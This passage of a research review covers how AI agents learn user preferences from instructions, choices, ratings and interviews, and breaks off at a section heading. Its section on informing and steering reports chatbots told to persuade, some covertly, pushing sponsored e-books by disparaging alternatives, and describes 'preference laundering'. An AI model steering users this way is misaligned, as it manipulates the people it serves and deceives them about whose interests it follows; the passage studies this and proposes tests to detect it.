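Learning the common answers cannot account for most of the gain on the survey questions, however. The version that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on demographic facts alone could also have learned them, but it did only about three points better than always choosing the most common answer. The version with interviews and survey answers must therefore have learned a good deal about how individuals differ. Ridge regression beat the twins similarly, by learning from other people's data how answers to the target question relate to the rest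 of a person's record.

A realistic spread of predictions also doesn't show that a model has learned about individuals. Fine-tuning on the older Twin-2K-500 answers widened the typical spread of predictions in the new studies from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's own answers, but the model recovered less of what was specific to each person. Bang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made simulated people more varied with common methods such as adding life stories or more randomness. With one model, the simulated people were then only 33% to 59% as consistent with their own earlier answers as real people are.

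A fairer test of fine-tuning would use one model and one group of people, and score every version on individual deviations. It would train one version on other people's answers to the test questions and another on those people's answers to different questions. The first version resembles an agent that helps many people choose from the same catalogue of sofas, since that agent can learn from what earlier customers liked. The second resembles an agent that has to decide whether its principal would want to move in with her sister. The gains that Park and colleagues found are weak evidence of how well this second agent would do.

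## Telling an agent what you want and showing it by choosing

Without other people's answers to learn from, an agent depends on its user's stated preferences, such as written instructions, and revealed preferences, such as past purchases.

### Thirteen lotteries, then thirteen more

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people's instructions or their choices help an agent more. They asked 267 people to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Next to each lottery, participants saw its average payment, how much the payment varied, the lowest and highest amounts, and the chance of winning the highest. With their choices still on the screen, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on this and saw no examples. They also decided whether an agent should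 receive their instructions or their choices.

Participants then made 13 new choices, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had to predict them. One copy had the person's instructions, and the other had the person's 13 earlier choices. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that the new choices would serve as the benchmark, because people might have tried to stay consistent with what they had written.

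Each participant received $5 plus the winnings from one lottery. A random draw decided whose choice of lottery counted: the participant's, that of the agent with the instructions, that of the agent with the earlier choices, or that of whichever agent the participant had picked. People who wrote bad instructions therefore risked playing a lottery they did not want.

| Type of question | Predicted from instructions | Predicted from choices |
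|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 questions) | 95% | 99% |
| Hard (5 questions) | 66% | 69% |
| Allais-type (6 questions) | 66% | 70% |
| All 13 | 71% | 74% |

With no information about the person, Claude was right 65% of the time, so instructions added about six percentage points and choices about nine. A standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices scored 75%, which suggests that Claude used the choices reasonably well. But nobody answered the same question twice, so it is unclear how much more accurate Claude could have been.

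Two hard or two Allais-type choices, rather than all 13, were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the instructions, but with two easy choices it reached only 68%. In one easy question, the better lottery paid $4 or $2, the worse one paid $3 or $1, and the better one was also more likely to pay its higher prize. Almost everyone answers such a question the same way, so the agent learns little about the person from the answer.

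### Why a sure $3 is hard to put into words

The Allais-type questions test for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Two of them were:

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| Question 2 | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

Question 2 is the same as Question 1 with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choices, people give each amount of money a value *u*, multiply it by the chance of winning that amount, and choose the lottery with the higher total. If winning nothing has a value of zero, someone who takes the sure $3 must have

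*u*($3) > 0.8 × *u*($4)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*($3) > 0.2 × *u*($4)

The same person should therefore prefer the 25% chance of $3. Many people instead take the sure $3 in Question 1 and the 20% chance of $4 in Question 2. Economists call this the common ratio effect. Another version, the common consequence effect, starts with a choice between a sure $3 and a lottery that gives a 75% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Both options include a 75% chance of $3, and removing it from each leaves the choice in Question 2.

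Someone who chooses this way might sincerely write "I prefer the safer option", and an agent following this instruction would get Question 2 wrong. "Take guaranteed money" would be more precise but would not have helped much in the second round, where Ellis and Huang replaced the sure payments in these questions with 95% chances. The earlier choices at least show the agent that the person is cautious in one situation and not in the other.

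Each person could show up to four such reversals in the first round, counting those in the opposite direction as well. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Ellis and Huang fitted a straight line to the relationship between reversals and accuracy, which implies these figures:

| Reversals in the first round | Predicted from instructions | Predicted from choices |
|---|---|---|
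| None | 77% | 78% |
| Four | 61% | 68% |

People who reversed more were harder to predict from either their instructions or their choices, but instructions lost more of their value. Ellis and Huang suggest that this is because these people have more to explain. A person who fits expected utility theory only has to convey how much they value different amounts of money, while others also have to convey how they treat different probabilities.

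The reversals may partly be mistakes. The average payments differ by 20 cents in Question 1 but by only five in Question 2, so people who choose somewhat carelessly could make more mistakes in Question 2. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, had 900 people put a money value on the lotteries and found no systematic preference of this kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method is biased.

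But if the reversals were only mistakes, they would also have made the earlier choices a worse guide, and it would be odd for the instructions to lose more accuracy than the choices did. People who choose carelessly might also write careless instructions, although the pattern remained when Ellis and Huang controlled for traits such as IQ and personality.

### What the instructions left out

Participants may have written poor instructions, or Claude may have followed good ones badly. To find out which, Ellis and Huang showed Claude each person's 13 choices and gave it the same writing task, then passed its description to an agent that saw nothing else. This agent was right 73% of the time, significantly more often than with the participants' own instructions and about as often as with the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey most of the information in the choices,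 which suggests that the problem was what people wrote.

The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, and Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people. An instruction like "go for the highest prize" can fail badly if an agent takes it literally. One easy question in the second round was a choice between a lottery with an even chance of $15 or $11.50 and one with a 25% chance of $15.50 and a 75% chance of $2.50. The second lottery has the highest prize but pays $7.50 less on average.

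Some people may have been able to describe their preferences better but not bothered, since an instruction that changed one of the agent's 13 choices had at most a one-in-26 chance of affecting the payment. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the descriptions it wrote gave an accuracy of 71%, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 reached 74% with the descriptions Claude wrote.

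People can also misdescribe their own preferences, as research on the limits of introspection would suggest. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of situations and choose the one where they would rather have an AI draft text for them. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort of composing the text mattered much more. Predictions based on what participants said mattered were right 57.7% of the time, worse than simple baselines, while predictions based on their choices were right 61.3% of the time.

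### A gap of less than half a question

In the lottery experiment, the agent given choices was more accurate than the agent given instructions by about 3.4 percentage points before rounding, or less than half a question out of 13. The two agents gave the same answer to three-quarters of the questions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The gap therefore implies that the agent given choices was right on about 57% of the disputed questions.

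The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. This doesn't show that about a quarter of people should write instructions instead, because luck could produce a similar split even if choices were the better guide for everyone to the same degree. Suppose the agents had a 25% chance of disagreeing on each question, and the agent with the choices had a 57% chance of being right when they disagreed. Over 13 questions, luck alone would still put instructions ahead for about 30% of people and choices ahead for about 48%.

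The actual split is so close to this that many of the 28% may have been lucky with their instructions. Some differences between people were probably real, given the results for those with many reversals, but 13 questions are too few to show which source suits a particular person.

When participants chose which agent to use, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate for them, leaving out ties. This was not significantly better than chance, and always picking the agent given their choices would have been right 62% of the time. Most participants (82%) picked an agent that they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, so mistaken beliefs explain much of why they picked the wrong one. Those who picked the agent given their instructions expected the instructions to work better, but on average they worked worse. Still, because many of the comparisons were decided by luck, even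 a well-informed participant would often have picked the less accurate agent.

Giving an agent both a user's instructions and their choices does not necessarily make it more accurate. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. In an earlier version of the study, with 147 participants, Claude was significantly less accurate with both than with the choices alone.

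But following the instructions is sometimes right. Someone who has ordered takeaways all year and writes "I want to cook more" is asking the agent not to repeat their past choices. An agent that kept ordering takeaways might serve them badly even if it predicted their behaviour well.

### Priorities and ratings in the PRISM data

Instructions to an assistant are often vaguer than instructions about lotteries, because people ask for answers that are accurate, creative or safe, and these words could mean many things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare such wishes with what people reward. Its 1,500 participants, recruited in late 2023, used sliders to show how important it was that an AI's answers were factual, well written, helpful, safe and creative, covered several viewpoints, and reflected their own values.

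Most participants then held about six conversations on topics they chose, some personal or controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. Most people said that nearly every quality mattered. Importance averaged 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and 89 for factual answers, but only 54 for reflecting the person's values. The paper therefore looks mainly at which qualities each person rated above their own average.

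They then compared answers to the same message. Suppose one answer about a headache includes a warning to see a doctor and another does not. If stated priorities match ratings, the warning should raise the rating more for someone who puts safety first than for someone who cares more about creativity. In simplified form, the model is

weight on a quality = average weight + *m* × the person's priority for it

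where the weight is how many rating points people give for more of the quality, and *m* shows whether people with a higher priority give more. If *m* is zero, stated priorities say nothing about the weight.

The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, or the density of numbers and names for factual content, and *m* averaged 0.00 across the seven qualities. When they used each model's reputation, meaning how safe, factual or creative other participants had found its answers, *m* was 0.85. A third measure, which combined text features according to how well they predicted people's impressions, gave 0.33.

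The first result therefore doesn't show that people don't know what they value. Cautionary phrases had almost no relationship with how safe people thought an answer was, so a person could value safety without favoring answers that contained them. The match with reputations was also specific to each quality. When Chen and colleagues paired people's priorities with reputations for a different quality, such as safety with creativity, the average match fell to about zero.

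However, reputations also average many people's impressions, so they contain less noise than a count of phrases in one answer. This may explain part of the difference. The effect is also small, at 0.85 extra rating points for a typical step up in both priority and reputation, while one person's ratings of the answers to a single message typically spanned 52 points.

### Asking for a shorter answer

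Length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. Answers that were one standard deviation longer than others to the same message received 5.6 more points. Lists and headings were linked to 1.9 more points, and refusals or phrases like "as an AI" to 2.1 fewer. Length may also have affected people's impressions of other qualities, since they tended to see longer answers as more factual. However, Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep answers to 50 words, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people would also prefer 800 words to 400.

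In the feedback people wrote after their conversations, Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. They estimate that someone who asked for a shorter answer in all their other conversations would give length about 6.2 points less weight than someone who never did, enough to cancel the usual reward. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only requests from earlier conversations.

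How people ranked the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. This suggests an assistant could learn more by asking whether an answer should be shorter than by asking how much the user values helpfulness. But the survey never asked how important brevity was, so the comparison is not entirely fair to abstract questions. People also wrote their requests after seeing real answers, and might not have known what to ask for beforehand. Chen and colleagues' software missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader found, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

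*Beyond Preferences* (2026) also found a difference between general wishes and particular judgments. It compared what PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave with the reasons other people gave for preferring one answer to another. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the general descriptions but 3.6% of the reasons, and words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the descriptions but 0.7% of the reasons. Directness came up more often in the reasons (14.2%) than in the descriptions (8.3%). These were different people judging different answers, but an agent that relied on the general descriptions could give too much weight to problems that rarely arise.

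### Six conversations per person

A real match between stated priorities and ratings may still be too weak to help an agent. To test this, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation that the model had not seen. A baseline that used the answers' features but nothing about the person was right 65.8% of the time. They then added personal information in various ways:

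| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched to model reputations | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Requests and other feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| A better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

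Even the best personal information corrected only about one pair in 770. Unlike in the lottery experiment, observed ratings were no more useful than stated wishes. *PRISM-X* (2026), which went back to some of the same people, also found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on individual ratings.

The reason is that six conversations with about four ratings each were not enough to tell people apart, even though their preferences differed. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and people's stable weights had a standard deviation of 0.17. A person one standard deviation below the average would hardly care about length (0.06), while someone equally far above it would care a great deal (0.40). But when Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

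Simulations confirmed that the correlation can be this low even when the differences between people are real. It was only 0.044 for length when the estimated differences were built in. The standard formula for how reliability grows with more data implies that an agent would need roughly 60 conversations before half of the variation in its estimates reflected lasting differences between people. A direct request for a shorter answer is useful partly because the agent can act on it without waiting for those conversations.

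Longer histories of choices should help. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices from each person. Sixty readers answered 34 questions about their reading habits and tastes, then picked the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best methods based on the survey answers reached about 61% to 63%.

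Much of this gap may come from how Chung and colleagues scored the model. They checked its accuracy on the test choices after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. With only ten test choices at a time, this can inflate the score substantially. If a model guessed at random and its ten sets of guesses were unrelated, its best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training produce related guesses, so the real inflation was probably smaller, but the 75.8% is not a reliable estimate.

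Choices show little advantage over survey answers in methods that this problem affects less or not at all. A simple statistical model trained on a reader's own choices was right about 62% of the time. Another model, which used survey answers to adapt what it had learned from other readers' choices, reached 63% for readers whose choices it had never seen. Chung and colleagues also used test choices to decide when to stop training this model, but they had hundreds at a time, so this probably inflated its score much less. A language model scored 61% both with survey answers alone and with a profile that another model had written from the reader's choices. The survey answers may not fully account for these scores, since readers share some tastes, but the experiment does not show that choices are generally a better guide than words.

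### Mistakes and options that never came up

An agent that learns from a person's choices also learns to copy their mistakes. If someone misreads a lottery and picks the worse one, an agent that later makes the same mistake for them is scored as accurate, while an agent that follows their instruction to take the higher average payment is scored as wrong. Some of the choices scored as errors for the agent with instructions in the lottery experiment may therefore have been ones that people would have been happy with. This cannot explain all of the errors, because that agent also did worse on the easy questions, where the better option was obvious. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that scoring gets harder when people's choices may not reflect what they want, for example when impatience makes them choose something they later regret.

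Their experiment also favoured learning from choices, because they designed the second set of lotteries to resemble the first. Everyday decisions can differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. A traveller may have taken the cheapest flight 20 times because none of those flights had a long layover. An agent that looked only at this record might book her on a flight from Melbourne to Washington with a 19-hour stop. She could have prevented this by telling the agent "no layovers over four hours", if she had thought of it.

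Instructions can cover choices that have never come up, such as what to eat on a diet that starts tomorrow or the lowest price an agent may accept when bargaining. But the person has to anticipate what might go wrong. If neither the instructions nor past choices cover a 19-hour layover, the agent has little basis for deciding whether the lower fare is worth it and would do better to ask before booking.

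## Assistants that ask questions and users who cannot yet answer them

An agent that asks questions before booking has to choose them, since most users will tolerate only a few. If users know the answers, the agent can work out which question it would likely learn the most from. But some users don't have an answer yet, and an agent that helps them find one may also influence their answer.

### Choosing the next question

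Suppose an agent is helping someone buy hiking boots. It has narrowed the choice to four pairs and thinks each is equally likely to suit her best. It can ask whether she wants to spend less than $100, or whether she wants deep lugs, the ridges on a sole that grip in mud. If she knows what she wants, her answers depend on which pair suits her:

| Pair that suits the buyer | Less than $100? | Deep lugs? |
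|---|---|---|
| A: $80, for smooth paths | Yes | No |
| B: $150, for smooth paths | No | No |
| C: $150, for muddy hills | No | Yes |
| D: $220, for muddy hills | No | Yes |

Entropy is a measure of the agent's uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that a given pair is the right one, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the pairs. For four equally likely pairs, *H* is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to single out one of four. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce this uncertainty:

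expected information gain = *H* before the question − average *H* after the answer

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

There is a one-in-four chance that the buyer will say yes to the question about price, which would leave one pair and no uncertainty. A no would leave three pairs, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question removes 0.81 of the initial 2 bits. Either answer to the question about lugs would leave two pairs, or 1 bit, so that question removes 1 bit and the agent should ask it.

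That assumes the buyer can answer. If she has never heard of lugs, she may guess, and her answer might fit the pair that suits her only 60% of the time. An equivalent formula shows what this does to the question:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the right pair were known

The agent still can't predict her answer, so the first term is 1 bit. But even if the agent knew the right pair, it would be almost as unsure what she would say (0.97 bits), so it gains only 0.03 bits from the question. Her answers about lugs would have to be right about 97% of the time for the agent to learn as much from them as from her answer about price.

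In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes this calculation with a language model. The model lists hypotheses, discards those that conflict with earlier answers and proposes several questions. It then estimates how someone would answer each question under each hypothesis, and asks the one with the highest expected gain. They tested the system on Twenty Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. When GPT-4o made up its own questions without the calculation, it identified 45% of 100 animals, 45% of 100 celebrities and 34% of 100 things. With the calculation, it identified 93%, 86% and 64%. When it instead chose the candidate question it judged most informative, it identified only 70% of the animals.

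Guessing a person's tastes is harder than guessing an animal because people's answers are less predictable, even to someone who knows their tastes. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, the calculation still improved the recommendations. A version that chose questions with uncertain answers, without checking whether the user could answer them reliably, did no better than letting the model choose its own questions.

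A high expected gain doesn't always make a question worth asking. If the buyer would be equally happy with pairs C and D, a question that separates them wastes her time, even though it would remove the agent's remaining uncertainty.

### Interviews with real people

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test of whether a language model can better predict real people's preferences by asking them questions. They told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but did not have it calculate information gain. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples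 that GPT-4 had invented. For comparison, others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, if their subject was online articles, labelled existing articles.

Participants then judged held-out cases: 16 articles, 28 stories about stolen bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers also rewarded faster learning by tracking how much the score improved after each minute.

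Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report in the final version of their paper that open-ended questions did better than written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the stories about bread. For articles, open-ended questions also did better than labelled examples. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. With only 20 to 30 people per method in each subject, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

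The interviews may have helped because people had trouble describing their preferences unprompted. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, although this could be chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but then accepted one that ended in .edu.

A transcript is awkward to use for an agent that will make hundreds of decisions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns a user's answers into a list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It starts with about ten examples of the tasks it will face, without the right answers. A language model compares the options in these tasks and asks about differences the user has not yet mentioned, until it judges that it has enough information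 or reaches a limit.

Once CLIPR starts work, the user accepts or corrects each of its decisions. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, it can ask another question and revise its rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions.

Letting the model decide when to stop asking questions is risky. An agent that calculates expected information gain can stop when no remaining question would yield enough information to justify asking it. CLIPR does not calculate this and relies on the model's judgment. GPT-4o had difficulty picking the most informative question about animals, which suggests that a model's judgment may be a poor substitute.

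Averaged over four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83.3% of kitchen tasks, compared with 64.0% for the interview method of Li and colleagues and 50.3% for a model given no information about the user. On two other sets of household tasks, CLIPR scored 47.8% and 67.1%, compared with 33.8% and 60.3% for the interview method. But CLIPR also received corrections while it worked, so the rules may not account for all of its advantage.

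Hyk and Saisubramanian then had 30 people answer up to five questions. On kitchen tasks like those in its examples, CLIPR scored 84.0% and the interview method scored 69.5%. On less familiar tasks, CLIPR scored 87.3% and the interview method 85.3%, too close to show which was better. With simulated users and 15 rounds of questions, the interview method got every familiar task right and CLIPR got 94.6% right, so a long enough interview may make the rules unnecessary.

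These tests measure how well an agent recovers preferences that already exist. For the simulations, the researchers wrote a fixed profile for each set of tasks and told the model playing the user not to add anything to it. The study with people also kept the profile fixed across methods. CLIPR itself assumes that preferences stay the same. If a user learned something that changed her mind, CLIPR might reject the new rule because the old one fit her recent decisions better.

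### Features the user has no view on

In *Beyond expert users* (June 2026), Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin argue that most agents, and most tests of agents, are designed for users who could answer any question about the task. But a first-time hiker choosing boots can't say how deep she wants the lugs to be. She also may not know that some boots run narrow, so she won't think to mention her wide feet.

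Their model of such users, COPREF, builds on the theory of constructed preference. Each user has a target item, such as a particular pair of boots, which settles what they would want on every feature. But the user begins with a view on only a few features, and the set grows during the conversation. If *S*ₜ is the set of features on which the user has a view at turn *t*, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features that the agent's message unlocks}

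At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations using only the features in this set. If width isn't in the set, an agent can find the right boots and still fail, because the buyer can't tell them from a pair that differs only in width.

Whether a message unlocks a feature depends on what kind of feature it is. The three kinds come from economists' work on how shoppers judge products:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the agent needs to do |
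|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | Ask a question |
| Experience | A style that people know they like when they see it | Show examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain the difference |

Examples and explanations can also unlock search features, but questions can't unlock the other two kinds of feature. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that uses a similar idea. Writers may not realise they want a warmer or less deferential message until the tool offers warmth or deference as a setting.

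To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. The agent asked about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each one, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Eleven people asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 14 asked for only one kind of help. People differed in which features they found hard, though requests for explanations were concentrated on a few technical features, such as shoulder style.

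Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The researchers counted these preferences as unlocked, but the study shows only that people wrote something when asked again. It had no comparison group that just got the question a second time, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the examples and explanations. The researchers also did not check a month later whether participants still wanted the same neckline. The women who chose posters after giving reasons for their tastes also had clear preferences at the time, but later liked their posters less.

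The researchers recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth. Still, it seems safe to conclude that many people will ask for help with some features of a product as simple as a sweater if the agent offers it.

### Five turns in a simulated shop

*Beyond expert users* also introduces COSHOP, a test in which agents help simulated users choose clothes, films or books. There are 100 users for each kind of product, and each user's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent can ask 20 questions and show ten items over up to five turns of conversation. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The attempt succeeds only if the user picks the target.

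When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full list of the user's preferences at the start, it was right 94.3% of the time on average. When it had to learn them through conversation, the figure was 27.6%. None of the five models passed 56% on any kind of product. The results for three of them were:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
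| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |

Some of the loss would have occurred even if the users had known what they wanted, because five turns left little time to ask. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran a version in which a question was enough to unlock any feature. GPT-5.2 then averaged 57.0%, compared with 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

The agents made things worse by rarely explaining technical features unless asked, so they never unlocked a credence feature. When they showed examples, they often described only the features the user had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, had the best average of the five, probably because it used all its turns and showed more examples.

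When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. When they gave two models access to users' past ratings, accuracy fell for both on all three kinds of product.

These scores are a poor guide to how often real shoppers would leave disappointed. COSHOP counts every item except the target as a failure, although someone who bought one grey jumper might have been just as happy with several others. The full list of preferences for a film covers about 88 features on average, far more than any real viewer has opinions about, so the fall from 94.3% to 27.6% starts from an unrealistic level of self-knowledge.

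The simulated users are also implausibly ignorant about some features. The researchers inferred which features each user would find difficult from what the real person had bought, not from what that person knew. As a result, all 100 clothes shoppers needed to see an example before they had a view on whether a garment should be waterproof, and all 100 readers needed an explanation before they had a view on a book's author. In other ways the users are too easy to help, because one suitable message is always enough for them to form a view, and they never forget a preference or change their minds. It is unclear which of these errors matters more. A language model also identified which features the agent's questions referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have earned no credit.

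Conversation can help even when users' preferences are fixed, because seeing a proposal can remind them to mention something they wanted all along. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), language models played parents, principals and other people choosing start times for ten San Francisco schools. Each simulated person scored timetables with a fixed formula. An agent found the best timetable in 65% of full conversations but only 17% of single exchanges, even when the simulated person tried to share everything at the start.

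COPREF doesn't really let an agent change what a user wants either. The target fixes every preference in advance, and the conversation only determines when the user becomes aware of each one. COSHOP therefore can't penalise an agent for talking a buyer into boots she didn't need.

### Informing and steering

A real buyer who has just learned about lugs may have had no earlier preference for the agent to uncover. Her eventual preference could depend on which features the agent explains and how favourably it describes them. This complicates measuring accuracy, because an agent can more easily predict a choice it has influenced. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes.

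Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed by GPT-4 influenced people's answers. About the same share of people said yes to each case whether GPT-4 had interviewed them or they had written a paragraph. This suggests that the interviews didn't shift answers in one direction overall. But they could have made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient, and those changes could have cancelled out.

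*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured each person several times and did find a change. It asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most participants discussed one of the dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to support the person's reasoning without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

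Afterwards, the people who had chatted weighed personal interests, particularly success and influence, more heavily against their obligations to others than the readers did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost vanished by the next dilemma. Even a change that brief could matter with a shopping agent, which often asks its questions and makes the purchase in one sitting. The experiment did not find that participants' advice became more alike, so it is unclear how much the shift affected what they recommended.

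The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot trying to change people's moral judgments had effects for two weeks, while chats on neutral subjects had none.

The clearest evidence about purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so about 20% of people should have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

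| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chat format alone had little effect, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large one, which labels did not significantly reduce. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported noticing any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their use of warnings and flat descriptions for the other books best predicted success. An agent that later treated these purchases as revealed preferences would learn less about the reader than about the sponsor.

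Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The evidence for this is weak, because few people can have wanted their book very much if most in every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about $7. The books also came from lists of popular titles, so the chatbots mostly had to move people between books they might have enjoyed anyway. Persuading someone to buy the wrong boots could be harder, though a real seller could also choose which customers to target.

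*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists language that subtly steers people towards particular choices as a manipulative chatbot behaviour. But an honest explanation of the lugs on a boot's sole will also lead some people to choose different boots, as it should, so a change in someone's choice is not enough to show that the agent steered them.

The random choice of sponsored books offers one way to tell the difference. Since sponsorship was unrelated to quality, honest information should have left sponsored books with about their 20% share. Developers could similarly give a shopping agent a reason to favour some randomly chosen products and check whether users buy more of them. They could also compare how the agent describes each option. The persuasive chatbot used 67 more words on sponsored books than on the others, while the neutral chatbot used almost the same number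 for both.

Another test is whether people stand by their choice after learning how the agent influenced it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was modest, but people may stick to a choice because they have already made it. It would help to ask again after they have read the book or worn the boots. In the simulated shop with the two chatbots, satisfaction was measured once buyers knew what they had bought.

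These tests work best when the agent is promoting a product, but even an honest agent with no sponsor has to explain either lugs or width first, and that order may affect what buyers choose. Developers could give every buyer the same facts in a random order. If buyers who heard about lugs first bought deeper treads than those who heard about width first, the order would have influenced what they wanted. To measure how well the agent had understood its users, developers would then need to compare its predictions with the choices of similar buyers who learned the same facts without it.

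## Simulated users compared with the people they stand for

Training and testing an agent that learns preferences takes many conversations with each user, and developers have to start again whenever they change the agent. They rarely have enough people for this, so they often use simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of the conversation. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each agent they tested. They also recruited 19 real people, who each needed about an hour and a half for six conversations. At that pace, 10,000 conversations would take about 2,500 hours.

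### A user made from a list

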